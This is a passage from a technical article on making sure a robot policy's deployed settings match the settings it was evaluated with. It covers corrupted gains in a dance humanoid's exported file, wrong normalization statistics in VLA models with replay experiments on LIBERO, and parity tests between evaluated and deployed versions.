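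The extracted specification also depends on when the program queries the robot. On Shehata's robot, the software rewrites all the gains whenever the operator switches between walking and dancing. A query made while the robot waits under its walking policy returns the walking gains, so the program has to extract the dance policy's specification while that policy is active.

### Reading the evaluated version

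Training frameworks often save the configuration of each run. AGILE, the humanoid workflow by Zhao and colleagues, also saves the identifier of the code version and any uncommitted changes. An engineer may well train with a new action scale before committing it, and the code version alone would then point to the old scale.

Such records can reveal changes that people have forgotten. For the third of the dance robot's eleven versions, Shehata added a training noise model that made the policy rely less on its drifting position estimate. Someone switched the noise model off to export a policy and did not switch it back on. The saved configurations show that every later version was trained without it. Those versions danced well, but they follow the position estimate. In one performance of almost ten minutes, the robot ended about 1.5 metres behind its starting point. Shehata has not yet tested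 whether restoring the noise model would prevent this.

A saved configuration still contains only declared values. A program can get effective values by reading the test environment while it runs. Isaac Lab's I/O descriptors, which its *Extensions Changelog* dates to August 2025, work this way. Isaac Lab's *IO Descriptors 101* shows parts of the resulting file for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The file lists the observations and actions in the order the policy uses, along with joint names, default angles, scales, history lengths, and the time steps of the simulator and policy. It also gives the path to the function that computes each observation.

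The exporter gets some of these entries by inspection. It runs the function that computes an observation, records the size and number type of the result, and looks up the joint names and default angles in the simulated robot. One default angle appears as 0.4000000059604645, the closest single-precision number to 0.4, so the exporter evidently read it from memory.

The units and axes come instead from labels typed by the programmer who wrote the function. The example file gives the unit of the gravity observation as m/s², but policies of this kind usually receive only the direction of gravity, as a unit vector, which is also what Asimov's firmware supplies. If Isaac Lab's function also returns a unit vector, robot code that relied on the label would supply a vector almost ten times too long. Reading a live environment therefore doesn't make every entry an effective value. A comment in the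 tutorial's code also marks the code's handling of the clipping range as incorrect.

The export command for an existing policy takes a task name but no checkpoint. It writes a descriptor of the task as the code defines it today, so if someone has changed the default pose since training, the descriptor contains the new pose. Isaac Lab can also write the descriptor at the start of training, which avoids that error but misses any settings engineers changed for the evaluation. For a release check, it would be best to write the descriptor from the same process that produces the test results.

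VLA models also need their normalization statistics. LeRobot used to store them inside the network's weights. Hugging Face now provides a script that moves the statistics from old checkpoints into separate preprocessing and postprocessing steps and removes the normalization layers from the network. This makes the statistics much easier to read and compare. But a hash of the weights no longer covers them, so the contract also needs hashes of the processing files.

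In the documentation's example for a converted model, the user passes in a dataset's statistics when creating the processing steps. If the team has added recordings to that dataset since training, the statistics may have changed even though the network has not. The extraction program should therefore read the statistics from the loaded processing steps.

Some of the evaluated version's behaviour is defined outside the policy's files. According to Hugging Face, LeRobot evaluations run the test environment's processing steps before the policy's own preprocessing. The environment's steps can rotate images to match the training data and handle differences in coordinate systems. A specification built from the policy's files would omit the rotation, so robot code could match every entry in it and still give the network upside-down images.

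### Reading the deployed version

On the robot's side, the specification can be spread across configuration files, the metadata in the policy file and the firmware's source code. Asimov's firmware reads the action scale, default pose, stiffness and damping of all twelve joints from the metadata. Its source code fixes the joint order and the scales for turning speed (0.25) and joint velocity (0.05). If a team trains a policy with a joint-velocity scale of 0.1, the robot will supply half the expected value, and the required metadata has no entry for that scale.

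The controller can write out all its settings after it has loaded the policy, using the same variables that it uses for control. This is more reliable than having a program search the source code for such constants, because the search might find the wrong ones. In Asimov's source, for example, motor_map.h also contains action scales and gains, but according to the guide, the firmware takes these from the policy file. The source code may also differ from the compiled program on the robot.

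A program should look for settings outside the policy file even when the file seems complete. For Shehata's robot, the file's metadata includes the length of the dance, but the engineer also registers the number of time steps on the robot. When the robot reaches that number, it switches back to its walking policy. The fifth version of the dance has 2,148 steps and ends abruptly. The sixth has 2,298 because Shehata added a three-second ending in which the robot comes to a standstill. If someone installed the sixth version and left the old number in place, the robot would start walking just before the new ending, at the same point where it fell when running the fifth version.

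Values such as delays may come from measurements on the robot. The robot developer Menlo based its simulated delays on the observed timing of the real firmware and communication path, according to *reinforcement learning deep dive system identification*, its account of matching its simulator to its hardware. A firmware update can make these values obsolete, so engineers would have to measure them again for each release that changes the firmware. If a manufacturer's controller is closed and undocumented, engineers may have to infer some of its conventions by moving the robot.

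### The dance robot's corrupted settings

For the dance robot that trembled and fell, the settings were already wrong in the policy file. Shehata, of the Tokyo company Arithmer, trained the policies in Isaac Lab and exported each one as an ONNX file with eleven metadata entries. The robot applies the gains from these entries whenever it starts the dance.

From the second version on, the simulator multiplied the gains by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2 during training and shifted the default joint angles by up to 0.02 radian. If the exporter reads the gains from a simulated robot instead of the original configuration, it gets that robot's randomized values. For a leg joint with a stiffness of 99.1, it could write anything from 79 to 119. The file would still have the right number of values, and each would look plausible.

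The paper doesn't describe the leak in this much detail, but one symptom fits this explanation well. Each time Shehata re-exported the policy, the robot was unstable in a different way. A new random draw would produce that variation, whereas a mistyped constant in the export code would have produced the same fault every time.

The severity is harder to explain. A default angle that is wrong by 0.02 radian changes the torque by only about 2 newton-metres at a stiffness of 99.1, and the policy had been trained on simulated robots with errors of this size. Perhaps the policy could not tolerate the errors in the file on top of the real robot's own differences from the simulator, or perhaps the exporter wrote much larger errors than expected from the training ranges. Shehata doesn't publish a corrupted file or say how far its values were from the correct ones.

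Shehata changed the export code to prevent the corruption and wrote a check that recognizes a corrupted file from its contents alone. A repair program restores the settings in seconds and keeps the trained weights, so the policy doesn't need retraining. Another check catches files exported without any settings. The paper doesn't say how the first check recognizes corruption. It could test for symmetry, since the left and right knees should have the same stiffness and separate random factors for each joint would make them differ. That test would fail if the simulator had multiplied every joint's stiffness by the same factor.

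The evidence that the repair stopped the falls is weak. Shehata used checked or repaired files from the third version on and reports stable deployments afterwards, but did not run the same policy on hardware with a corrupted file and then with a repaired one. The number of trials per version was also small. The third version could dance on a hard floor without a rope for 22 seconds, while the second needed a foam mat and a steadying hand. Shehata attributes this improvement to the new noise model and treats the two versions as a controlled comparison. But if the second version ran on a corrupted file, both the noise model and the file changed between versions, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to either change.

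Shehata also believes that nobody had reported this type of failure before. That claim is unconfirmed, but the conditions for the failure were visible in published code. In Isaac Lab's tutorial, the function that records default angles reads them from the first robot in the scene, with a comment that this "assumes that all robots have the same joint offsets". Random offsets break that assumption, so if they are active when the exporter runs, the descriptor contains the first robot's random pose. The tutorial includes no warning about this and no report of it happening.

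### Why the two records must be independent

Suppose the exporter draws a factor of 1.2 for a knee with a stiffness of 99.1. A program could then find these values:

| Where the program reads | Knee stiffness |
|---|---|
| Training configuration | 99.1 |
| Simulated robot at export | 118.9 |
| Policy file | 118.9 |
| Robot's controller after loading | 118.9 |
| Actuator's report | 118.9 |

If the program takes the evaluated specification from the policy file and the deployed one from the controller, both contain 118.9 and the check passes. This is useful for confirming that the robot loaded the file correctly, but it misses the error, which happened earlier. A comparison can find only errors that arise between the two places where the program reads. The program should therefore read the evaluated specification before the export and the deployed specification as late as possible, ideally from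 the actuators' own report.

The same problem arises without any randomness. Asimov's guide includes a script for adding metadata to a policy file. The user types the gains into the script, and the example sets the hip roll stiffness to 394.8. If someone copies the script and forgets to replace that number, the file and the robot will both have 394.8, and only the training configuration will show that the policy was trained with a different value.

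Code can override the configuration when the environment starts, so reading the configuration alone is not enough. Values read from a running simulator reflect those overrides, but they may also include random perturbations. ProtoMotions' *G1 Whole-Body Tracker*, a guide to another training framework, describes exporting a policy without starting a simulator. This keeps random perturbations out of the exported settings, but the export also misses any change that takes effect only when the simulator starts.

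Engineers can start the test environment with the random variations switched off, read its values, and compare them with the configuration before comparing either with the robot. If the two disagree, something has changed the settings on the evaluated side, and there is no point in checking the robot yet. If the evaluation used random gains, the specification should record the central value and the range. The robot should match the central value, because a software error that uses up part of the range leaves less tolerance for the hardware.

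The programs that read the values should also be independent where possible. If both use the same function to sort the joints and that function has a bug, both lists will be wrong in the same way.

### Removing the second copy

Some developers try to avoid the comparison by keeping only one copy of the settings. If the robot reads its joint order from the file the training software produced, nobody can mistype it in a second file.

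I/O descriptors specify a policy's inputs and outputs. Zhao and colleagues export the network with a descriptor, which their software uses to build the observations, map the actions to joints and set up the history buffers. The same descriptor works for a second simulator and the real robot, and only the code that supplies the robot's state changes. They transferred policies for five kinds of task to hardware, using two humanoid models.

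Exploy, a software library, goes further by exporting the calculations themselves. Bellicoso and Wollschläger explain in *Exploy* that the library runs the simulated environment and traces it, recording each mathematical operation as it happens. The RAI Institute's *Isaac Lab Framework*, which documents one of Exploy's adapters, lists separate calls for computing the observations and processing the actions. The resulting ONNX file takes the robot's state and returns actuator commands. A C++ program runs this file on the robot, so nobody has to translate a scale, a joint order or a formula by hand.

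The other packages differ in how much they leave to the robot's code:

| Software | Included with the policy | Left to the robot's code |
|---|---|---|
| AGILE, by Zhao and colleagues | description of inputs, outputs and history | building them from the description, supplying the state |
| Exploy, by Bellicoso and Wollschläger | calculations from robot state to commands | supplying the state, executing the commands |
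| ProtoMotions | calculation of joint targets, with stiffness and damping | supplying the inputs, executing the targets |
| genelab | scaling and clipping of inputs | ordering the inputs, computing joint targets |
| Asimov | action scale, default pose, gains | scaling and ordering the inputs |

A shared file removes the need to copy settings by hand, whereas a check finds a copying error only after someone has made it. Sharing the file also saves work at every update. Asimov's users can change the gains, scales and standing pose by replacing a single file, with no risk of combining a new network with old gains. For a small team that releases often, packaging the settings with the policy is probably a better first step than writing a program that compares two handwritten configurations. Exploy offers the most complete version of this packaging, although its developers publish no error counts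 and describe the project as under light maintenance.

Someone still has to supply the robot's state in the form the file expects, and sensor drivers can use the wrong axes or units. The simulator may also provide a quantity that the robot can't measure directly. The first observation in the ANYmal-D example is the linear velocity of the robot's body, which the simulator provides exactly but a real robot usually has to estimate from other sensors. That estimate can be poor even when the name, unit and size all match.

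On the output side, the firmware may clamp or smooth a target, or ignore a request it has acknowledged. Some software also overrides the gains on purpose. When Shehata's software takes over from the manufacturer's walking controller, it holds the robot's pose with an ankle stiffness of at least 150, then shifts gradually to the new policy's gains over three seconds. This keeps the robot from collapsing, but the effective gains differ from the policy's configured gains during the transition. The contract should list the override and its duration as an intended difference, and the program should check that the override ends.

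Tracing records only the operations that run, so if the code treats a fallen robot differently and the robot never falls during the export, the recording lacks that branch. According to Isaac Lab's guide to its LEAPP export tool, LEAPP does not support branches that depend on the values being processed. It also can't trace calculations written with NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work. Engineers have to rewrite these parts or keep them in the robot's code, where they need a separate check.

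A single shared copy can also pass a wrong value directly to the robot. To export a policy, LEAPP creates an environment with one simulated robot, runs it for five steps by default, and verifies that the exported file reproduces the outputs from those steps. This can catch a badly converted operation or a mistake in the network's memory. But suppose random variation is still active and has shifted the knee's default angle by 0.02 radian. The original and exported calculations both use the shifted angle, so their outputs agree and the verification passes. To catch the error, engineers have to compare that angle with the one in the training configuration.

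## Measuring the effect of wrong action-scaling statistics

Comparing hashes can show that two versions of a policy use different normalization statistics, but not how differently the robot will move. Tai's single-author preprint on the ExecSpec method (June 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, gives a formula for the change in the robot's commands. It also tests in simulation whether changes of this size make tasks fail.

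### When two deployments are the same policy

Tai divides an executable policy into five parts. They are the learned model, the code that prepares images and instructions for it, the normalized format of its actions, the unnormalizer selected by a key, and the controller conventions, such as the gripper's sign, the control rate and the handling of chunks. The robot's command comes from applying the last two parts to the model's output:

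command = controller conventions(unnormalizer(model output))

Two deployments are equivalent if they issue each command with the same probability after every possible history of observations. For a deterministic policy, this means they issue the same command after the same history.

Equal checkpoints do not guarantee that two deployments are equivalent. Suppose two deployments differ only in their statistics and receive the same history. The model returns the same output z in both. If the two unnormalizers turn z into different commands, the deployments behave differently after that history, so they are not equivalent.

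The proof also requires that the controller conventions preserve the difference between the unnormalizers' results. If the unnormalizers return 1.2 and 1.5 for a policy output and the controller clips both to 1, the wrong statistics have no effect for that output.

### One dimension worked through

The statistics for each action dimension are two numbers, the 1st and 99th percentiles of that dimension in the training data, written q01 and q99. Tai's unnormalizer maps an output of 0 to q01 and an output of 1 to q99:

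command = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

Dimensions that the mask exempts, often the gripper, pass through unchanged.

Suppose the intended quantiles are −0.5 and 0.5, and the deployed ones are −0.8 and 0.6. For z = 0.5, the intended command is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0, and the deployed command is −0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4 = −0.1. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the displacement for any output, provided the masks match:

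displacement = (change in q01) + z × (change in q99 − q01)

In this example, the result is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1. If the dimension is the hand's forward motion, a policy output that should keep the hand still instead moves it slowly backwards.

The error changes with the output z, from −0.3 at z = 0, through zero at z = 0.75, to +0.1 at z = 1. Because the error is linear in z, the largest error for outputs between 0 and 1 is always at z = 0 or z = 1. An engineer can therefore find the worst case from four numbers, without running the model or the robot.

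The worst case may be rare in practice, so Tai's verifier estimates the typical error from recorded actions. It normalizes the actions with the intended statistics, decodes the results with both sets of statistics, and measures the distance between each pair of decoded actions, which Tai calls "drift". The resulting report, which Tai calls a certificate, gives the average drift, its quantiles, and the share above chosen thresholds. It also lists any difference in the masks, any displacement of the gripper, and the dimensions that moved most.

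### The scale in OpenVLA's code

Tai presents the formula above as the one used by OpenVLA, an openly published VLA model. But OpenVLA's code, in the file *modeling prismatic*, produces outputs between −1 and 1 and decodes them differently:

command = q01 + 0.5 × (z + 1) × (q99 − q01)

With this formula, z = 0.5 lies three quarters of the way from q01 to q99. The intended statistics give −0.5 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.25 and the deployed ones give −0.8 + 0.75 × 1.4 = 0.25, so the wrong statistics no longer cause an error for this output.

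This discrepancy probably doesn't affect the paper's main results, because they start from recorded commands rather than a model's outputs. For example, a recorded command of 0, the middle of the intended range, becomes 0.5 on one scale and 0 on the other, and both decode to −0.1, the middle of the deployed range. The choice of scale makes no difference as long as the program uses the same one to normalize and to decode.

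The replays suggest that Tai's program used the same scale to normalize and decode actions. If it had normalized to the −1-to-1 scale and decoded from the 0-to-1 scale, a command of 0 would have become −0.5 even with the correct statistics, and few replays would have succeeded. On the first group of tasks, 28 of 30 succeeded.

The discrepancy does affect a separate check, which Tai describes as a test of the OpenVLA-style interface. The check decodes a set of normalized actions under three wrong keys and reports average displacements of 0.137 to 0.212. The paper doesn't give the range of those actions, and the displacements are wrong if it was −1 to 1. If it was 0 to 1, the displacements are right, but the check didn't use OpenVLA's rule. The reported agreement to about seven decimal places only confirms that the displacement formula follows from Tai's own decoding formula.

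Copying the formula into a release check for OpenVLA would therefore give wrong numbers. On the −1-to-1 scale, the displacement is the change in the range's midpoint plus z times half the change in its width, which is −0.1 + 0.2 × z in the example. The contract should record the scale of the model's output as well as the statistics.

### Replaying demonstrations with the wrong statistics

Tai used recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks grouped into Goal, Spatial, Object and Long. Each action contains six numbers for the change in the hand's position and orientation, and one for the gripper. According to Hugging Face's documentation, all seven lie between −1 and 1.

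For each demonstration, Tai's program normalized the recorded actions with the intended statistics, decoded them with another set, and replayed the result from the recorded starting state. The program used no neural network. The task, starting state and normalized actions stayed the same, so any change in the outcome had to come from the decoding statistics.

Some demonstrations fail in replay even with the correct statistics, because small differences in the simulation can make a grasp fail. Tai began with 30 demonstrations per group and kept only those that succeeded when decoded with the correct statistics. This left 28 for Goal, 26 for Spatial, 28 for Object and 23 for Long.

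The wrong statistics came from related datasets, and someone could easily choose them by mistake. LONG-V2, for example, holds the statistics for the Long tasks, and MIXED-ALL holds those for a mixture. If a model was trained on several datasets, OpenVLA's code requires the user to name the key for a set of statistics, but it checks only that the key exists. People also borrow statistics deliberately. The model card *pi05 base pytorch* describes a base model that came without statistics. The uploader added those of a related LIBERO model so that the software would run it, and the card warns that the resulting score does not measure the original model's ability.

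Tai reports these results for complete substitution:

| Tasks | Statistics used | Average drift | Actions with drift of 0.20 or more | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | SPATIAL-V2 | 0.151 | 8.3% | 8 of 28 |
| Goal | LONG-V2 | 0.202 | 47.2% | 2 of 28 |
| Goal | MIXED-ALL | 0.132 | 0.4% | 5 of 28 |
| Spatial | GOAL-B | 0.179 | 14.6% | 4 of 26 |
| Spatial | LONG-V2 | 0.173 | 34.5% | 0 of 26 |
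| Spatial | MIXED-ALL | 0.114 | 1.6% | 3 of 26 |
| Object | GOAL-B | 0.264 | 89.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Object | SPATIAL-V2 | 0.158 | 17.0% | 0 of 28 |
| Object | LONG-V2 | 0.179 | 26.9% | 0 of 28 |
| Object | MIXED-ALL | 0.147 | 10.3% | 0 of 28 |
| Long | GOAL-B | 0.197 | 41.8% | 0 of 23 |
| Long | SPATIAL-V2 | 0.159 | 13.2% | 0 of 23 |
| Long | MIXED-ALL | 0.136 | 2.5% | 1 of 23 |

All of these demonstrations had succeeded with the intended statistics. The samples are small, but the effect is too large for that to explain it. Even zero successes in 28 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%, which is still very low. The Object results are less realistic than the others because Tai had no statistics from a released model for those tasks and computed the intended set from the demonstrations.

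Tai also mixed the intended and wrong statistics in steps of a quarter. On Goal with LONG-V2, successes went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and then 2. On Spatial with the same statistics, they fell from 26 to 9, 1, 0 and 0. The rise from 0 to 2 on Goal doesn't contradict the trend, since a hand that misses an object at one offset may happen to knock it into place at a larger one.

### The controls

Tai ran several controls to exclude other causes. The most important replaced the intended statistics with themselves, and all 28 Goal demonstrations succeeded again at every step of the series. Tai had selected demonstrations that succeeded once in replay. If some had done so only by luck, a few would have failed on repetition.

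In another control, switching off a filter that removes actions with almost no movement left the three Goal results unchanged at 8, 2 and 5 successes. The gripper was not responsible either, since the masks matched and the gripper's drift was zero in every substitution. One set of deliberately corrupted statistics, with an average drift of 0.305, left one success, and a second set, with an average drift of 0.607, left none.

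Tai also replayed the original recorded actions without normalizing them. On Goal, 27 of 30 replays succeeded, one fewer than after normalizing and decoding with the correct statistics. Normalizing and decoding should return the original actions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the movement filter or rounding changed the actions slightly. If so, at least one demonstration was close enough to failure for a slight change to affect whether it succeeded.

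### A small drift is not a safe one

The table gives little support for using average drift to rank errors. On Goal, MIXED-ALL had lower drift than SPATIAL-V2 but left fewer successes (5 versus 8). With 28 demonstrations, a difference of three could be chance. But on Spatial, GOAL-B had slightly more drift than LONG-V2 and left four successes, while LONG-V2 left none. On Object, every substitution left no successes, so there is no ranking to compare with drift.

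One likely reason is that the drift combines movement and rotation in a single distance. Tai's breakdown by dimension makes it possible to roughly separate the two. For Goal, the average errors in the three position dimensions add up to 0.105 for SPATIAL-V2, 0.129 for MIXED-ALL and 0.238 for LONG-V2, which matches the order of the success counts. On Spatial, MIXED-ALL and GOAL-B have similar totals, 0.085 and 0.097, and similar results, while LONG-V2 has 0.243. Much of GOAL-B's drift is in rotation, and many objects can probably tolerate a slightly twisted hand better than a misplaced one. Six cases are too few to establish this, but an engineer reading such a certificate should look at the dimensions before the average.

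The direction of the errors over time must matter too. LIBERO's actions are relative, so an error of 0.05 that always points the same way adds up to five full-strength commands over a hundred steps. If the error alternates in direction, most of it cancels, even though the average drift is the same.

Tai does find that failures become more common as drift increases. For Goal, the paper pools 336 replays with partly or completely wrong statistics, and the correlation between drift and failure is 0.472. By range of drift, the failure rates are:

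| Average drift | Replays | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 70 | 28.6% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 103 | 48.5% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 112 | 73.2% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 37 | 94.6% |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 14 | 92.9% |

The 336 replays reuse the same 28 demonstrations, so they provide less information than 336 independent replays would. Even so, a gate that passed every drift below 0.05 would have let through errors that made 20 of 70 replays fail.

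The experiment does not show whether an even smaller drift would be harmless. Displacement is proportional to the share of wrong statistics in the mixture, so the quarter mixtures have the smallest errors in this experiment. For MIXED-ALL on Goal, the average drift at a quarter is about 0.033. The lowest row of the table must therefore contain mostly drifts between roughly 0.03 and 0.05, with little or nothing near zero. On Spatial, the average drift for a quarter of MIXED-ALL's error is about 0.03, and 12 of 26 replays failed.

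Tai relates drift to safety using a margin, the distance from a successful action to the nearest one that would cause failure. If the drift is smaller than the margin, that action is still acceptable, but it leaves the hand in a slightly different place, where the next margin may be narrower. Tai doesn't claim to know these margins, and nobody has published them for ordinary tasks. In a release check, the drift can help engineers decide how urgently to investigate a change in the statistics, but not whether to accept it.

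### Live policies

Replaying a demonstration doesn't correct errors along the way. If the hand is 2 cm too far left, the replay continues with the same recorded actions. A live policy gets the hand's actual position from the next camera image and may move it back. In the worked example, the policy could hold the hand still under the wrong statistics by raising its output from 0.5 to about 0.57.

A live policy can also do worse than a replay. Once the hand is off course, the camera may show scenes that are missing from the training data, and the policy's next actions may be poor. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), a study of a compressed VLA model, cites earlier evaluations in which measurements without a live policy gave unreliable estimates and even unreliable rankings of live performance. Tai used replay to exclude the model's own mistakes, and claims only that wrong statistics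 alone can turn a success into a failure.

A policy that predicts actions in chunks can correct itself only when it computes the next chunk. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) points out that a fault in the robot's response to commands doesn't appear in the first image, because the robot hasn't moved yet. The same is true of wrong statistics, so during its first chunk a live policy can't correct the error any more than a replay can. With chunks of eight actions and an error of −0.1 per action, the hand would be almost a full command behind before the policy could respond.

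*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well live policies compensate. This benchmark changes the simulated robot but not the LIBERO tasks. In one test, commands are 5 to 50% too strong or too weak. The leading model, π0.5, succeeded in 93.2% of these trials on average, compared with 96.9% normally. Across nine models, success rates fell by about 1 to 12 percentage points, far less than in Tai's replays.

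But this test is easier for a policy to handle than wrong statistics. Multiplying a command by a factor leaves zero at zero, so the policy can still keep the robot stationary. Wrong statistics usually also shift zero and rescale each dimension differently, which changes the direction of the movement.

Cui and colleagues also rotated the commands by 2 to 25 degrees about the vertical, as if the camera and arm were miscalibrated. π0.5 fell to 75.1% and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, to 67.3%. Yet rotating a command by 25 degrees moves its end point by 43% of its length, less than the 50% from the largest error in strength. The live policies apparently coped much better with a hand that moved too far or not far enough than with one that moved in the wrong direction, which is another reason not to rely on the size of the displacement alone.

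One model, X-VLA, lost less than a percentage point in both tests. It outputs absolute poses, and Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the arm keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in relative actions can accumulate. Absolute poses may not help when the statistics are wrong, because wrong statistics would move the goal.

Severe interface faults also make live policies fail in simulation. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to reproduce published scores with a common testing program. Confusing absolute and relative actions reduced success to 0%. Giving X-VLA the robot's state from the wrong source reduced its success on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%. In *ActionShift*, a benchmark that hides the action conventions from trained policies, success falls from nearly perfect to almost zero.

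### A test on real arms

Nobody appears to have published a replication or hardware version of Tai's experiment. The closest study is *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which examines how a VLA model should scale its actions while it learns one task after another. They trained π0.5 on sequences of five tasks and ran it on one or two real arms, with ten trials per task.

In one arrangement, they trained and tested each task with its own statistics, and the average final score was 62.0 out of 100. In another, they trained the same way but tested every task with the first task's statistics, and the average fell to 25.9. This average includes the first task, for which the statistics were correct, so the other four probably averaged even less.

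In a third arrangement, Hong and colleagues used the first task's statistics for both training and testing, and the average was 77.0. In the sequence that began with stacking bowls, the score was 97.2 with matching statistics and 51.3 when only the test used the first task's statistics. Most of the drop in score therefore seems to come from the mismatch rather than from the first task's statistics being bad.

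The damage depended on which task supplied the statistics. In the sequence that began with bowls, the mismatch reduced the score from 74.2 to 51.3. When the same five tasks began with pressing a button, the score fell from 78.5 to 22.0. Pressing a button involves little movement in several joints, so the percentiles for those joints are close together. If the robot uses them to decode an action for folding a towel, the movement is much too small.

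This is good evidence that live policies on real robots cannot always correct for wrong statistics, but it is not a direct test of ExecSpec. Hong and colleagues changed the statistics for both the robot's state and its actions, so the network's inputs were wrong as well as its outputs. They did not measure Tai's drift, and some of their errors were probably much larger than those between related LIBERO datasets. A direct test would change only the unnormalizer, by a known amount, and count how often a live policy on a real arm still succeeded.

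### Configuration bug or different policy

Tai argues that a policy deployed with the wrong statistics is a different policy, and that a program can detect the difference before the robot moves. The opposing view is that the policy hasn't changed and someone has only made a configuration mistake, which engineers have always known can ruin a run.

The addition barely strengthens the argument, because programs also detect many ordinary configuration bugs in advance. OpenVLA's code, for example, rejects a key that doesn't exist. The main claim follows directly from Tai's definition of equivalence, so the disagreement is over whether that definition is useful.

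If a team tests a robot with the GOAL-B statistics and ships it with LONG-V2, the test results don't describe the shipped robot, even if the cause is called a bug. Calling it a bug also assumes that somebody recorded the intended value, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the shipped value with.

Choi and colleagues found that this record is often missing. OpenVLA crops its images during evaluation, but its paper doesn't mention the crop, and leaving it out lowers the score by about three percentage points. Another model, GR00T, needs a reading of the hand's pose that exists only in an internal version of the simulator. Without it, the model scored 0% on that benchmark. With the missing pieces rebuilt, it reached 59.7%, eight points below the published score. Choi and colleagues found these settings only by comparing intermediate values with those of the original code. A user who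 ran GR00T with the public simulator would not have departed from any documented configuration, so it would be odd to call the 0% score the user's bug.

The two views also lead to different decisions about deliberate changes. Adding a rate limiter is not a bug, so the first view gives no reason to repeat the tests. On Tai's view, the arm with the limiter runs an untested policy, which is the safer assumption.

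Taken literally, though, the definition is too strict. It requires identical commands after every history, so a policy that differs only by rounding counts as a new policy, and almost every exported network would fail. Engineers need a tolerance, but Tai's replays show that one is hard to justify for errors much larger than rounding.

The definition can also be too lenient, because it compares the commands sent to the controller, not the resulting forces. Shehata's dance policy outputs target joint angles. If its file contains a wrong stiffness, the policy still sends the same targets after any given history, so the correct and corrupted deployments could be equivalent under this definition even if one of them falls. Tai's controller conventions could be extended to cover gains, but the comparison would then have to be between torques, which depend on both the robot's motion and the policy's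 output.

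## Running the tested and shipped versions on the same inputs

Tai's definition of equivalence compares the commands that two deployments send after the same history. Engineers can't try every history, but they can record some and run both versions on them, which is called a parity test. The test compares what the code computes, so it can reveal faults that a comparison of settings misses, such as a smoothing factor that has the same value in both versions but opposite meanings.

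### A parity test step by step

Engineers first record timestamped raw sensor readings from an evaluation run, because the deployed version has to build its own observations from them. They also save the observation, network output and joint targets that the evaluated version computed. For runs on the robot, UniLab tells users to log the full observation, the full action and the clock time at every step.

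Both versions must start from the same internal state. Depending on the policy, this includes the previous action, the history buffer, the last smoothed command and any actions still waiting from an earlier chunk. Starting the recording at a reset is easiest. Restoring a saved state can be less reliable. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) is a simulated benchmark that changes the scene while a robot arm is working. Its restored states drifted by up to 1 cm, so it starts a fresh simulator process for each run and repeats all the actions from the initial reset.

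If the policy uses random numbers, setting the same seed in both versions may not be enough, because a Python library and a C++ library can produce different numbers from the same seed. Saving the numbers and passing them to both versions is safer.

A program then runs both versions on the recorded readings with no motors connected. Neither version's commands affect the recording, so an error at one step doesn't change the next reading. The exception is the previous action, which many policies take as part of their observation. If the program supplies the recorded previous action, an error can't carry over to the next step through that input. If each version uses its own previous action, errors can grow from step to step, but the test also covers the code that stores the action. It makes sense to run the test both ways.

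The knee example from the first section shows how to find the fault. Suppose the knee is at 0.50 radians, the scale is 0.351, and the default angle is 0.30 in the tested version but 0.40 in the shipped one. The network outputs below are invented.

| Stage | Evaluated version | Deployed version | Deployed version, given the correct observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
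| Observation | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Network output | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Joint target | 0.265 | 0.442 | 0.365 |

The observations differ, so the first fault lies in the code that subtracts the default angle. All later values differ too, which could hide a second fault. To look for one, engineers can give the deployed network the correct observation and compare the later values again. The network outputs now match, but the target is still 0.1 radian too large because the deployed version uses the wrong default angle again when it decodes the action.

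Each stage needs its own tolerance. Running the tested version twice on the same recording shows how much its results vary, and the tolerance can't be smaller than that. The program should report the largest error for each joint, because an average over 29 joints and thousands of steps can hide a brief, large error in one knee.

Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation*, describe parity checks for a 56-gram drone that avoids obstacles with an event camera, a sensor that reports changes in brightness instead of complete images. They trained the network in one software library and copied it to another, and the copy agreed with the original to within 0.000005. They then reduced the network's precision and compiled it for a small processor. Before flights, they replay frames from earlier flights through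 the compiled program and compare its actions with the reference actions. They report a correlation of 1.00.

Correlation is a poor measure for comparing the two versions' outputs because it ignores constant errors in scale and offset, which are two of the most likely interface mismatches. If the reference turning commands are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the drone's are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is still 1.00, even though the drone turns half as fast as it should. The largest absolute difference between the commands would reveal both kinds of error.

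### What a test of the exported network misses

It is tempting to compare only the original network and the exported one, because both accept the same array of numbers. On the drone, though, the network's main layers run on one part of a chip, while an ordinary processor core assembles and normalizes the frames and limits the outputs to between −1 and 1. A second circuit board then converts the two outputs into a turning rate and a forward speed. For the speed, it uses

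speed = ½ × (output + 1) × maximum speed

The maximum speed is 3.5 metres a second, so an output of 0 commands 1.75 metres a second. If the second board multiplied the output by the maximum speed instead, an output of 0 would command the drone to stop. The original and exported networks would still agree. Replaying frames through the compiled program would also miss the mistake if the test compared only the program's two outputs. The test has to include the last command that software computes.

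A test that starts with finished observations also misses faults in how those observations were produced. Ou and colleagues found in simulation that a pole one pixel wide is visible when they generate events at the camera's full resolution of 320 × 320 and then shrink the result to 64 × 64, but disappears when they render the scene at 64 × 64 from the start. Two programs can therefore produce arrays of the same size from the same scene, with an obstacle missing from one of them.

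The comparison can also miss timing faults. The drone's policy makes 13.3 decisions a second and receives three frames spaced one decision, or about 75 milliseconds, apart. If the shipped program took frames half as far apart, an approaching pole would move half as far between them, and the network could react too late. A test can reveal this fault if it uses individual frames with time stamps, but not if it uses stored groups of three.

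### Rounding, precision and kernels

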